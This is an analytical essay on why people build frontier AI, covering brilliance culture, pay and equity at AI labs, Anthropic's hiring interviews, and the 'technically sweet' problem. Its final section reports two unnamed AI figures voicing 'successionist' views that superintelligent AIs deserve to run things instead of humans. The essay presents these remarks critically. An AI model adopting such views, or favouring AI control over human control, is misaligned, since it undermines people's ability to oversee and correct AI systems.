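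Elizabeth Spiers argues in *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites* (2026) that technology's richest men despise learning for its own sake. Thiel pays young people to skip college, and Andreessen boasts of avoiding introspection. The head of a company that generates music with AI claimed that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. But Spiers also says that these men like to advertise their high IQs. Someone can admire intelligence as a trait, much as one might admire height, and have no patience with scholarship, so Spiers's charge is compatible with Maria Farrell's, even though the two look like opposites. Graham's view is also compatible with both if the Valley expects everyone to be clever and ranks them by what they build.

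The claim is plausible for founders and investors, but none of these writers studied who gets hired, promoted or listened to inside a frontier lab, where it would matter most.

### What the brilliance studies found

Researchers have better data on universities. In 2015 the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues published a survey in *Science* of about 1,800 American academics in 30 disciplines. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements about brilliance, for example that being a top scholar in their field "requires a special aptitude that just can't be taught". The more the academics in a field stressed brilliance on average, the smaller the share of its doctorates that went to women. The correlation was about −0.6, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Academics in mathematics, physics and philosophy stressed brilliance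 much more than those in education and psychology. The researchers attributed the pattern to a common stereotype that links brilliance with men and so makes women feel unwelcome in fields that prize it.

Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, argued that the important difference between the fields was in mathematics. Across 28 of the fields, the share of women correlated more strongly with applicants' average quantitative scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test (−0.79), than with beliefs about brilliance (−0.58). When they controlled for quantitative scores, verbal scores and the ratio of the two, the estimated effect of those beliefs fell by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

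Cimpian and Leslie replied in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”* that those three measures largely duplicate one another, which makes a model's estimates unreliable. The duplication was more than 110 times the usual limit. Taken literally, one estimate implied that a modest change in the ratio of scores would cut the share of women by 17 times the difference in that share between history and mathematics. In 22 models that avoided the problem, beliefs about brilliance still predicted the share of women.

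The reply refutes that model but doesn't quite settle the question. Ginther and Kahn also tried leaving out the ratio and giving more weight to fields with more respondents, and the effect of the beliefs was again not significant. With only 28 fields, such choices can determine the result. Even when Cimpian and Leslie added only the quantitative score, it predicted the share of women more strongly than the beliefs did (−0.63 against −0.37).

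Later tests mostly found the same pattern. *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* (Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie, 2015) found it using the general public's beliefs about which fields need brilliance. *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* counted those words in students' anonymous online reviews and found fewer women and fewer African Americans in the fields where students used them more. In *Factors Influencing High School Students’ Interest in pSTEM*, the correlation was again −0.6, this time using teenagers' beliefs about 21 fields. But in *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, university students mostly disagreed that their own field requires brilliance, although those in physics and mathematics agreed more than the others.

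Research has challenged the explanation more than the pattern. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,680 participants, most of whom judged invented job advertisements. Some advertisements asked for a high IQ and natural intelligence, and others for hard work. Women were more interested in jobs where more of the employees were women, even when the advertisement stressed brilliance. So women may avoid physics largely because few women are there already.

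These studies make it likely that AI labs value brilliance, since the labs recruit heavily from mathematics, physics and computer science, but they don't show that the labs value it above other qualities. The 2015 survey included 47 computer scientists, all at universities, and was published before OpenAI existed. It also asked what success in a field requires, and people can think a talent is necessary without thinking it makes someone admirable. Some fields may in fact require exceptional ability. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, takes no position on whether any do.

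### Intelligence against character

For *An Emphasis on Brilliance Fosters Masculinity-Contest Cultures*, Andrea Vial and colleagues studied 870 members of the public and 1,347 academics from more than 30 disciplines. People who thought a field or organisation valued brilliance also tended to see it as ruthlessly competitive. The researchers described a "competitive struggle for intellectual dominance", a phrase quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ruthless Competition, Top-Dog Cultures, and Too Few Women*. In Henrich and Gil-White's terms, people in such places expect colleagues to use their intelligence to intimidate others rather than teach them. The study measured how people perceive these workplaces and did not observe whether anyone in them was less honest or kind.

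Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went to prison for fraud after stealing billions of dollars from his customers. Slobodian's New Statesman essay quotes a technology chief executive who wrote, after Bankman-Fried's fall, that he had "always seemed low-IQ to me". The remark criticised Bankman-Fried's intelligence rather than his dishonesty. It is only one person's remark, but it is what we would expect from someone who sees intelligence as the main virtue and other failings as evidence of a lack of it.

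There is also evidence against the claim. In 2009 Netflix published a description of its culture that rejected "brilliant jerks" because they did too much harm to teamwork. The need for such a rule suggests that other companies tolerated them, but many managers had apparently had enough, since the description became famous in Silicon Valley. In *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men*, published in Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell recalls a weekend in 2009 with technologists who were brilliant, modest and curious, and who discouraged self-promotion. He thinks that culture has since shrunk but still exists.

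The labs' own history offers a better test, because it includes choices between talent and trust. According to former employees, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, one of the most talented research groups in the world, mainly because they did not trust its leaders, so they can't have thought that intelligence excused everything. If Amodei is right that recruits choose between labs partly by their safety practices, some of the most sought-after people in the field care about prudence. Prudence is the virtue that matters most for AI, but nobody has measured how researchers at the labs rank it against intelligence.

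### Authority outside one's field

Greer, whom Henry Farrell quotes at length, describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that anyone clever enough can grasp, and perhaps master, any subject. Greer partly admires this, because technologists ignore credentials and give outsiders and heretics a hearing, while Washington's policy experts each know one narrow subject and read little about others. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) is less friendly. It describes Thiel, Musk and Andreessen as believing that their superior judgement lets them see through conventional thought. That belief can bring enormous returns in venture capital, which rewards being right when everyone else is wrong, but it works less well when they carry it into politics.

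The clearest case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk and a small team of mostly young engineers set out to remake the US government in 2025. One of its recruiters spoke of cutting the federal budget by a third, but federal spending rose that year. Henry Farrell finds it ironic that the reading list includes James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which many technologists take as an attack on big government. Scott was criticizing anyone who imposes a simple plan on a society without understanding how it works, which could include engineers.

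Musk also had this authority because he had spent more than $250 million on the election and the president had given him the job. Authority spreads from one field to another outside technology too, as when people ask actors about foreign policy. Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts this, because a learner who can't tell which of the great hunter's habits make him successful will copy many of them and listen to his opinions on other things.

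The labs' behavior is more mixed than the critics suggest. Amodei writes confidently about authoritarian governments and economic policy, though he trained in neither. Yet Anthropic also gave a philosopher, Amanda Askell, a leading part in shaping its models' character, so it doesn't assume that engineers can do everything. Spiers would answer that technology companies hire linguists to improve their models while disparaging the kind of people who become linguists. Whether such experts can overrule the engineers would be a good test of how much the companies value their expertise, but outsiders rarely see that.

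### Intelligence and moral worth

This is the most serious of the four claims, and the evidence for it comes mostly from people outside the labs. Slobodian's New Statesman essay discusses Curtis Yarvin, a blogger popular on the technology right, who proposed taking the vote from South Africans with an IQ below 120. It also discusses Richard Hanania, who once called, under a pseudonym, for the forced sterilisation of everyone with an IQ below 90 and has since disowned those writings. Hanania does not come from Silicon Valley, but he has said that most of his readers come from the technology right. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* cites a *Guardian* investigation that found a network promoting race science had received years of funding from Silicon Valley.

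The example closest to AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence influenced many people at the labs. In the 1990s he wrote a racist email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he has since apologised for it. But even that claim was about ability, and someone can hold false beliefs about who is intelligent without believing that intelligent people matter more.

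Others who take IQ seriously reject that step. Slobodian lists the economics blog Econlib among the places that celebrated the rise of the clever. Yet in Econlib's *IQ With Conscience* (2017), a self-described "IQ realist" told fellow realists who forget common decency that they "embarrass intelligence itself."

Effective altruism is stronger counter-evidence, because it so strongly influenced Anthropic's early staff. Its followers give equal weight to the interests of strangers in poor countries, however intelligent those strangers are. Many also spend money on the welfare of chickens and even shrimp, which would be odd if they thought intelligence confers moral worth. A few people in AI do think that cleverer machines would deserve to rule, but admiring clever colleagues isn't evidence that someone holds that view.

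### How "doomer" became an insult

The word "doomer" first referred to people who expected oil shortages or ecological collapse to end civilisation. Around 2018 it became an internet meme about a gloomy young man who had given up on life, and by 2023 people in technology used it for anyone who feared AI. Followers of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 half as a joke, opposed them. They believed people should develop technology as fast as possible, and they mocked "doomers" and "decels". Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, both added the movement's abbreviation, "e/acc", to their social media profiles.

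In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many in the Valley blamed the movement for the fiasco, so being afraid of AI now looked like a way to lose. The label "doomer" carries less stigma at the labs than among startups, as Sun noted, but it still stings there. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he gets very angry when people call him one.

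The insult "doomer" works partly because it merges an estimate of risk with a temperament. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and still go to work cheerfully every morning. Others could dispute her estimate with evidence, but calling her a doomer only criticizes her for being gloomy.

Young researchers have particular reason to mind the label. Graham argued that discouragement is more powerful than encouragement, because many people can refuse to do what everyone around them is doing, but few can keep working on something nobody around them cares about. He thought surroundings matter most in the early and middle years of a career. If he is right, the label may affect where young people work and what they say aloud more than what they believe.

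A small change in stigma could have a large effect on what people say. Suppose a lab hires 100 researchers, and 40 of them privately think it is moving too fast. Five don't care what anyone calls them and say so. The other 35 will speak only after ten colleagues have, so they stay silent, and a newcomer concludes that 5% of the staff are worried. If ten of the 40 didn't care what they were called, instead of five, all 40 would speak. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured how much the label silences people at the labs. It may deter them less now that Altman and Amodei have both asked for limits on AI, since a junior researcher takes little risk by agreeing with the boss.

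Status can also discourage people from building powerful AI. Among effective altruists, a job that makes AI more capable may need more defending than a job in safety research. When young researchers choose an employer, they also choose whose approval they will want for the next several years.

### Labs and physics departments

Prizing brilliance is not enough to make people build dangerous technology, since philosophy departments prize it too. Mathematicians and physicists had this culture long before AI labs did, and many lab researchers brought it with them from graduate school. The labs differ from academic departments more in what a person can do to win admiration.

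Graham observed that in mathematics and physics only one's peers matter as an audience, and they can judge ability fairly reliably. In technology, talent is harder to judge and a wider public matters. Researchers at a frontier lab want the respect of a few dozen specialists, but customers, investors and journalists also judge each new model, often within hours. A mathematician can win lasting respect with a proof that took ten years and will never be used. At a lab, the surest way to impress both audiences at once is to help build a more capable model before a rival does.

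The episode in physics that most closely resembles the labs is the work at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Physicists with the same peer culture built the atomic bomb there, mostly from fear that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and Joseph Rotblat became the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. In 1985 he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the work should stop, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

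## The view that money and power drive them

People who build frontier AI get rich, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, who earned ordinary salaries. The simplest cynical explanation is that pay and shares bring people to the labs and keep them there, that the founders also want control, and that they use the mission to win over recruits, regulators and the public. On this view, talk of saving humanity attracts idealists, and warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because people can come to sincerely believe things that let them keep a very well-paid job.

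OpenAI's addition of a for-profit arm gives some support to the cynical view. In 2017, while its founders were discussing how to raise more money, Brockman asked himself in a private journal what would take him to $1 billion. But the view also covers thousands of employees, and outsiders can check whether it holds for them. If money decides where researchers work, they should join whichever company offers the most and leave when another offers more.

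### What the labs pay

Some of the firmest figures on pay come from OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has to file public accounts. In 2025 it had 110 staff on average, who received £87.3 million in pay and about £168 million in shares, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). That is about £2.3 million each. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported that the average had been £1.1 million a year earlier and that researchers were paid the most.

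Anthropic's staff cost the company more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Their shares and options were worth far more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), citing company filings, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. When the shares went on sale at $83, each option was worth about $80. Employees also held 1.1 billion shares and similar awards, bringing the total value to nearly $250 billion.

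That averages more than $40 million for each of the 5,300 employees, but early hires hold much of it. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* that an estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, have more than $100 million. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, which would put the typical employee at around $10 million. This wealth is on paper and varies with the share price.

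*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a study that used US Census earnings records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. The gap has grown fivefold since 2001. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. Cynics attribute this shift to pay, but companies also had computing power that universities couldn't afford, so researchers who cared only about their experiments would often have moved too.

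High pay is also poor evidence of greed, because it depends on what the employer stands to lose. Ning Mingliang (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that companies set a top researcher's pay according to the damage they would suffer if a rival hired that person. A headhunter told the technology publication Zhineng Yongxian that only about 200 people in China can lead the training of a very large model. A handful at each company earn more than 100 million yuan a year, or about $15 million. One failed experiment can cost far more than several researchers' salaries, so an employer may pay that much to someone who would have worked for a tenth of it.

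### The hiring contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence and tried to hire its rivals' best researchers, reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed them, adding that they were cheap compared with the value a company creates. Ning reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

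Briefly's *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* says Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. *The New York Times* reported that the researcher had first turned down about half as much. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, refused a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025.

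Still, researchers didn't simply move to whoever paid most. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apparently didn't expect them to, since he brought homemade soup to an OpenAI researcher he wanted to hire. Shortly before the contest began, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. In January 2026 two of Tulloch's fellow co-founders returned to OpenAI, which they had left in 2024. Ning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150%. Meta had laid off some of the 785, so the count overstates how many chose to leave.

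The researchers who turned Meta down to stay at Anthropic may look like idealists, but they also profited from staying. Investors valued the company at about $62 billion in March 2025 and at about $1 trillion in November 2026. Each existing share rose by less than the company's valuation because Anthropic issued new shares in between, but the gain was still very large. To judge the researchers' motives, we would need to know what gain they expected when they turned Meta down.

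### What a job offer reveals

Economists infer what people want from the offers they refuse. If someone takes the lower-paid of two jobs, its other advantages must be worth at least the difference in pay to them. But the mission is only one of the differences between the jobs that could explain the choice.

Suppose Ines, a few years into her career, has all-cash offers from two labs, one for $2 million a year and the other for $5 million. She takes the $2 million offer, and her friends conclude that the first lab's mission is worth $3 million a year to her, but they have left out several things.

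- **Shares:** Half of the $2 million is in shares at today's price. Ines expects them to rise, and even after allowing for the risk that they fall, she values them at $2.5 million. That accounts for $1.5 million of the gap.
- **Computing power:** The first lab would give her experiments $6 million more of computing each year. If she values each extra dollar at 10 cents of salary, this accounts for $600,000.
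- **Colleagues:** She expects to learn enough from the people there to earn more later, which she values at $500,000 a year.

The mission, her friends' admiration, a shorter commute and her dislike of the other lab's director must together account for the remaining $400,000. If she were slightly more hopeful about the shares, nothing would remain to account for, and she would take the job even if she thought the mission was nonsense.

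In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions to estimate that the median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents were academics, so the rate may be quite different at a frontier lab. But the result suggests that scientists will give up some of their own pay for the resources to do their work.

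The friends could also be wrong in the other direction. Ines's refusal of an extra $3 million shows that the job's other attractions are worth at least that much to her, but she might have refused an extra $20 million too. How much her choice tells us about her also depends on how rich she already is, since $3 million means much less to someone with $40 million in shares than to someone with student debt.

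Ilya Sutskever faced a similar choice in real life. He earned about $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016 and told *The New York Times* in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares of its own to give him, so expected equity can't explain much of his choice. He might have believed in the mission, wanted to direct research at a new laboratory full of talented people, or both.

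### Do scientists pay to be scientists?

In the best-known study of this kind, the economist Scott Stern examined whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them take part in open science, for example by publishing their results. Simple comparisons of pay can't show whether they do, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Suppose a strong scientist gets two offers of $190,000 from companies that allow publishing and one of $210,000 from a company that doesn't. A weaker scientist gets one offer of $90,000 with publishing and two of $110,000 without. Each scientist would have to give up $20,000 to publish. Yet the average offer is about $157,000 with publishing and $143,000 without, which makes the jobs that allow publishing look better paid.

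Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around the problem by comparing the multiple job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. The more scientific jobs paid less, even when he left out universities. The result depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding the trade-off between pay and scientific work.

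Stern measured the pay cut that the market attaches to being able to publish, but individual scientists differ greatly in whether they would accept it. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industry would give it up for no extra pay. People who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society would need more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money would need less.

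People can accept even a real pay cut for different reasons. *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some wanted to publish to advance knowledge, while others wanted a reputation that would raise their pay later. An employer can't tell the two groups apart when hiring them, but the second group may soon ask for more money or leave.

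*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (Balsmeier and Pellens, 2016) found a 28% pay gap between academia and industry, which narrowed to 13% after accounting for differences between the people who choose each career, so part of the apparent sacrifice remained. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a study in which high-ability graduates at startups earned about 20% less than their peers at established firms. These graduates particularly valued autonomy and the chance to work on the newest technology, neither of which requires devotion to a mission.

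None of these studies covers frontier labs, but they suggest that high pay there is not clear evidence that researchers care mainly about money. Employers have to pay more when a job has features that employees dislike. The labs keep many of their methods secret, and Sauermann and Roach found that the scientists who rated their own ability highest wanted the most compensation for giving up publishing. If some researchers fear that the work is dangerous, a lab may have to pay them extra for that too. A very high salary can therefore be a sign that the people receiving it have scruples, though it also suggests that they will act against those scruples for enough money.

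### The "permanent underclass"

Some young people in technology want to get rich because they fear that AI will trap everyone else in a "permanent underclass". If machines can do all the work that people do more cheaply, workers can no longer earn a living or bargain for better conditions. Those who already own capital can rent the machines and grow richer, while everyone else stays in the economic position they held when AI overtook them.

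In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Truex interviewed Sun, who had written about the idea of a permanent underclass for *The New York Times*. Sun called the idea a meme and hyperbole, and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. But the great majority of the people she knew in the AI industry expected AI to increase inequality and make it harder to move up. She often heard people in their twenties say they had to take a particular job to escape the underclass, as though failing to get into Google, Anthropic or OpenAI now might ruin them for good.

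This differs from ordinary greed, since someone who wants safety could in principle stop once they have enough. But nobody knows how much will be enough in an economy without wages, so the fear can keep a person accumulating money for a long time. The more certain a young engineer is that the labs will succeed, the more urgently she needs shares in one, even if she would rather they failed. By joining she helps to bring about what she fears, but she may reason that one engineer has little effect on when powerful AI arrives and that the job will make her much more financially secure.

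Sun's evidence comes from conversations across startups, venture capital and the labs, and she didn't measure how often the fear determines where someone works. The fear explains the choices of young employees better than those of founders, who are in no danger of joining an underclass. Sun noticed that Altman and Amodei spoke less about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. She took this as a sign that they had meant the earlier warnings, since they would have had no reason to stop if the warnings had been marketing. It also suggests that money affects how openly they say what they believe.

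### Control without wealth

Founders often have to choose between money and control, because investors usually want a say in the company. In a 2017 study of 6,130 American startups, the management scholar Noam Wasserman found that each further degree of control founders kept, such as the chief executive's job or a majority of the board, went with a valuation about a fifth lower. The pattern appeared in companies more than three years old. Investors may also be quicker to replace the founders of promising companies, which would explain some of the pattern, but it seems many founders give up money to stay in charge.

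Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, the company he ran. He was already rich. Since he had no direct stake in the company's profits, a critic who thinks he is self-interested should look at power and fame before money. The size of a founder's fortune, or a pledge to give it away, is also weak evidence of how much the founder wants control, because a chief executive could donate every share and still decide when to release a model.

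A person may want control because they enjoy it or because they don't trust anyone else with it. The second reason follows from the labs' argument that the outcome depends on who builds AI. Someone who expects AGI to transform the world might care much more about control than about any amount of money. The two reasons lead to the same behaviour until somebody equally trustworthy is ready to take over. A founder who wanted only a good outcome would then be willing to step aside, while one who enjoyed being in charge would find reasons to reject the successor.

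Anthropic's founders gave some power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of five members with a special class of shares. The trust can appoint more directors over time, and eventually a majority of the board, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. But the founders and employees can still overrule it if they act together. A founder might accept this arrangement because he wants a check on his own judgement, or because he wants to appear to have one while keeping the final say. Most employees have no such power to gain, so the desire for control can explain only what a few people at the top of each lab do.

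### Who joins Anthropic now

A company's motives can change as different people join, even if none of its existing employees change their minds. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, according to Nolan. The company had no product in 2021, and anyone who mainly wanted money had safer ways to make it, so the job put off many of the people the founders didn't want.

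That filter weakened as the shares became valuable and the staff grew past 5,000. Ning cites a count showing that Anthropic's typical researcher has been there for less than ten months, so at least half joined when investors already valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry to academia cared more about salary and access to resources. If Anthropic now hires more people like them, we should expect more of its researchers to care about pay, though many may also believe in the mission.

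A person familiar with the matter told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Amodei has questioned whether newer Anthropic employees are joining for the right reasons. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers don't follow a fixed script. Two former employees said the stock question was added later, and posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025.

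The question probably worked best before candidates knew about it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and 40 mainly about money. At first, 90% of the mission group and 30% of the money group give a convincing answer, so 54 and 12 pass, and 82% of those who pass care mainly about the mission. Then the question appears online, and the share of the money group who answer convincingly rises to 85%. Now 54 and 34 pass, and the mission group's share falls to 61%, close to the 60% it would have been without the question.

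These numbers are invented, but candidates do prepare. Mills reports that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. The founder of one coaching firm pointed out that this makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. The candidates who most want the money have the most reason to pay for a coach, and they can say they would accept the loss of their shares without having to lose them.

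Once many candidates rehearse their answers, asking how they would feel if the stock went to zero can even put honest candidates at a disadvantage. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy. They wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a sustainable business, and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Plenty of people who care about safety would be unhappy to lose several million dollars, so a company that wants truthful employees should perhaps worry more about candidates who say they wouldn't mind.

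Interviewers can learn more from what candidates have already done, which is harder to fake. Anthropic also asks candidates how they handled a moral quandary, though a coach can help polish that story too. The question about stock may still do some good by warning recruits that the company might one day sacrifice their shares. That warning would make it harder for them to complain if it did.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that "we remain true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and people at the centre, and that Anthropic set out to prove a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices supports that reply, but recruits have a strong reason to tell him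 that. Their choices once they are free to sell their shares will be more informative, because those who came only to get rich will then have less reason to stay.

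## The view that they are indifferent to the consequences

Belief, admiration and money are reasons to build powerful AI, but they don't explain why the prospect of catastrophe doesn't deter people. The bluntest explanation is that the builders don't much care what happens to everyone else. As with Ines, we can test this by imagining that the person did care about others and asking whether they would still do the work.

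Critics use the word "indifferent" for three states of mind. Some researchers are so absorbed in a problem that they hardly think about what a solution would do. Others have thought about it but believe that AI will come whatever they do. A few wouldn't mind if AI took control from humans, or would prefer it. People in the first two groups may still care a great deal about others.

### "Technically sweet"

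The best-known phrase for absorption comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. In April 1954 he told a government board reviewing his security clearance that people who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about its use only after they have made it work, according to the transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Oppenheimer was explaining a change of mind about the hydrogen bomb, but people often quote the remark as a confession about the atomic bomb, which he gave as an example.

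In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee chaired by Oppenheimer unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The members thought the bomb had a better-than-even chance of working, but objected because they believed its existence would make the world worse. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". By early 1951 physicists had a much better design. Oppenheimer told the board he could hardly imagine that the committee would have taken the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by then. He said that in the committee's later reports on the weapon, the moral and political issues "were never again mentioned".

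President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, a year before the better design, so the committee may have dropped the moral question because he had already decided it, rather than because the new idea was beautiful. Oppenheimer also said that if the members had had the later technical knowledge, they would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. He had reason to play down his scruples in 1954, since his accusers said he had delayed the weapon, but he still told the board that the idea of using such bombs on cities had always bothered him.

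Geoffrey Hinton is a purer case. His work on neural networks underlies today's AI models and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, described in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

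Ten years later, Hinton said that while he was helping to develop AI he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks" (Chelsea Sun, 2025, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*). That is hard to reconcile with what he told Bostrom, and with his remark at the same meeting that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he also said then that he didn't expect AI before 2070. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had assumed that superintelligence was far in the future and that "we could worry about it later". So he seems to have seen the danger but left it for a later generation to deal with.

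People can believe in a danger without feeling it, even when it seems close. In 2023, after leaving Google to speak freely about AI's risks, Hinton told the New Statesman that he believed his own warnings intellectually but not emotionally, because the idea of AI taking over was "too awful".

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought absorption could become a compulsion (Weizenbaum 1975). He described compulsive programmers, in a portrait that reappeared in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as bright, dishevelled young men who work twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, as fixed on the console as a gambler on the dice. They can talk only about their programs and are happy only at the computer. Unlike professionals, who write programs to solve other people's problems, they treat the problem mostly as an excuse to use the computer. Weizenbaum traced the attraction to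 fantasies of omnipotence. In his account, people who believe they are all-powerful have to keep testing that belief, and a computer lets them do so for hours.

Weizenbaum collected no data. He described what he saw around him and borrowed his diagnosis from psychiatry. His portrait also fits frontier labs less well than it fitted the computer rooms of the 1970s. Training a frontier model takes a large team and a great deal of money, so nobody does it alone. And the programmers he described wanted certainty and control, which neural networks don't offer. As Hinton pointed out in his Nobel interview, nobody programs what a network learns from its data or knows exactly how the result will work. If that uncertainty attracts researchers, their motive is probably closer to curiosity than to a wish for control.

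### "It will happen anyway"

Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI, and in technology more broadly, believe the path of technology is already set. They reason, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." How true this is of a particular job depends on how easily the lab could replace the person doing it. Fatalists go further and conclude that because AI is coming, nothing they do about it matters.

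Even if AI is certain to come, a researcher can still affect when it arrives, how well its makers understand it and whether anyone catches a fault in time. Her effect will probably be tiny, but with stakes this high a tiny effect can matter. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If her work raises or lowers that risk by just one part in a million, it changes the expected number of deaths by 800. Nobody can measure effects that small, and she may not know whether her work raises or lowers the risk. But someone who cared about other people would want to find out, and the belief that "it will happen anyway" gives her a reason not to.

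Fatalists can also apply their view selectively. According to Sun, lab researchers more commonly believe that AI will end disease and make people's lives longer and happier. A researcher who expects her own work to bring those cures sooner can't also say that it has no effect on the dangers, because if the lab would have managed just as well without her, she deserves neither the blame nor the credit.

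Hinton told an interviewer in 2025 that science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. He was less comfortable with this reasoning when he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

### People who would let AI take over

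Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take charge in place of humans. Sun described two private conversations in which prominent people in AI came close to this view. At a conference workshop, a man complained that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI. He was more worried about "what if the monkeys [humans] are still running the show?" He thought superintelligent AIs would be more deserving than humans and that preserving a future for them mattered more.

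The other conversation took place on a walk with someone Sun called very influential. They were discussing what people would do if machines did all the work, and the man suggested they might wear headsets and watch perfectly personalised AI videos, with no power over society but plenty of pleasure. When Sun asked whether anyone would want that world, the man said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year.

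Sun named neither man, and called such views "successionist-lite". She didn't think they were common in the labs, and the suspicion of posturing that Qureshi raised may apply to these remarks too. Two remarks can't show how many people agree with them, but Sun was troubled that such influential people made them.

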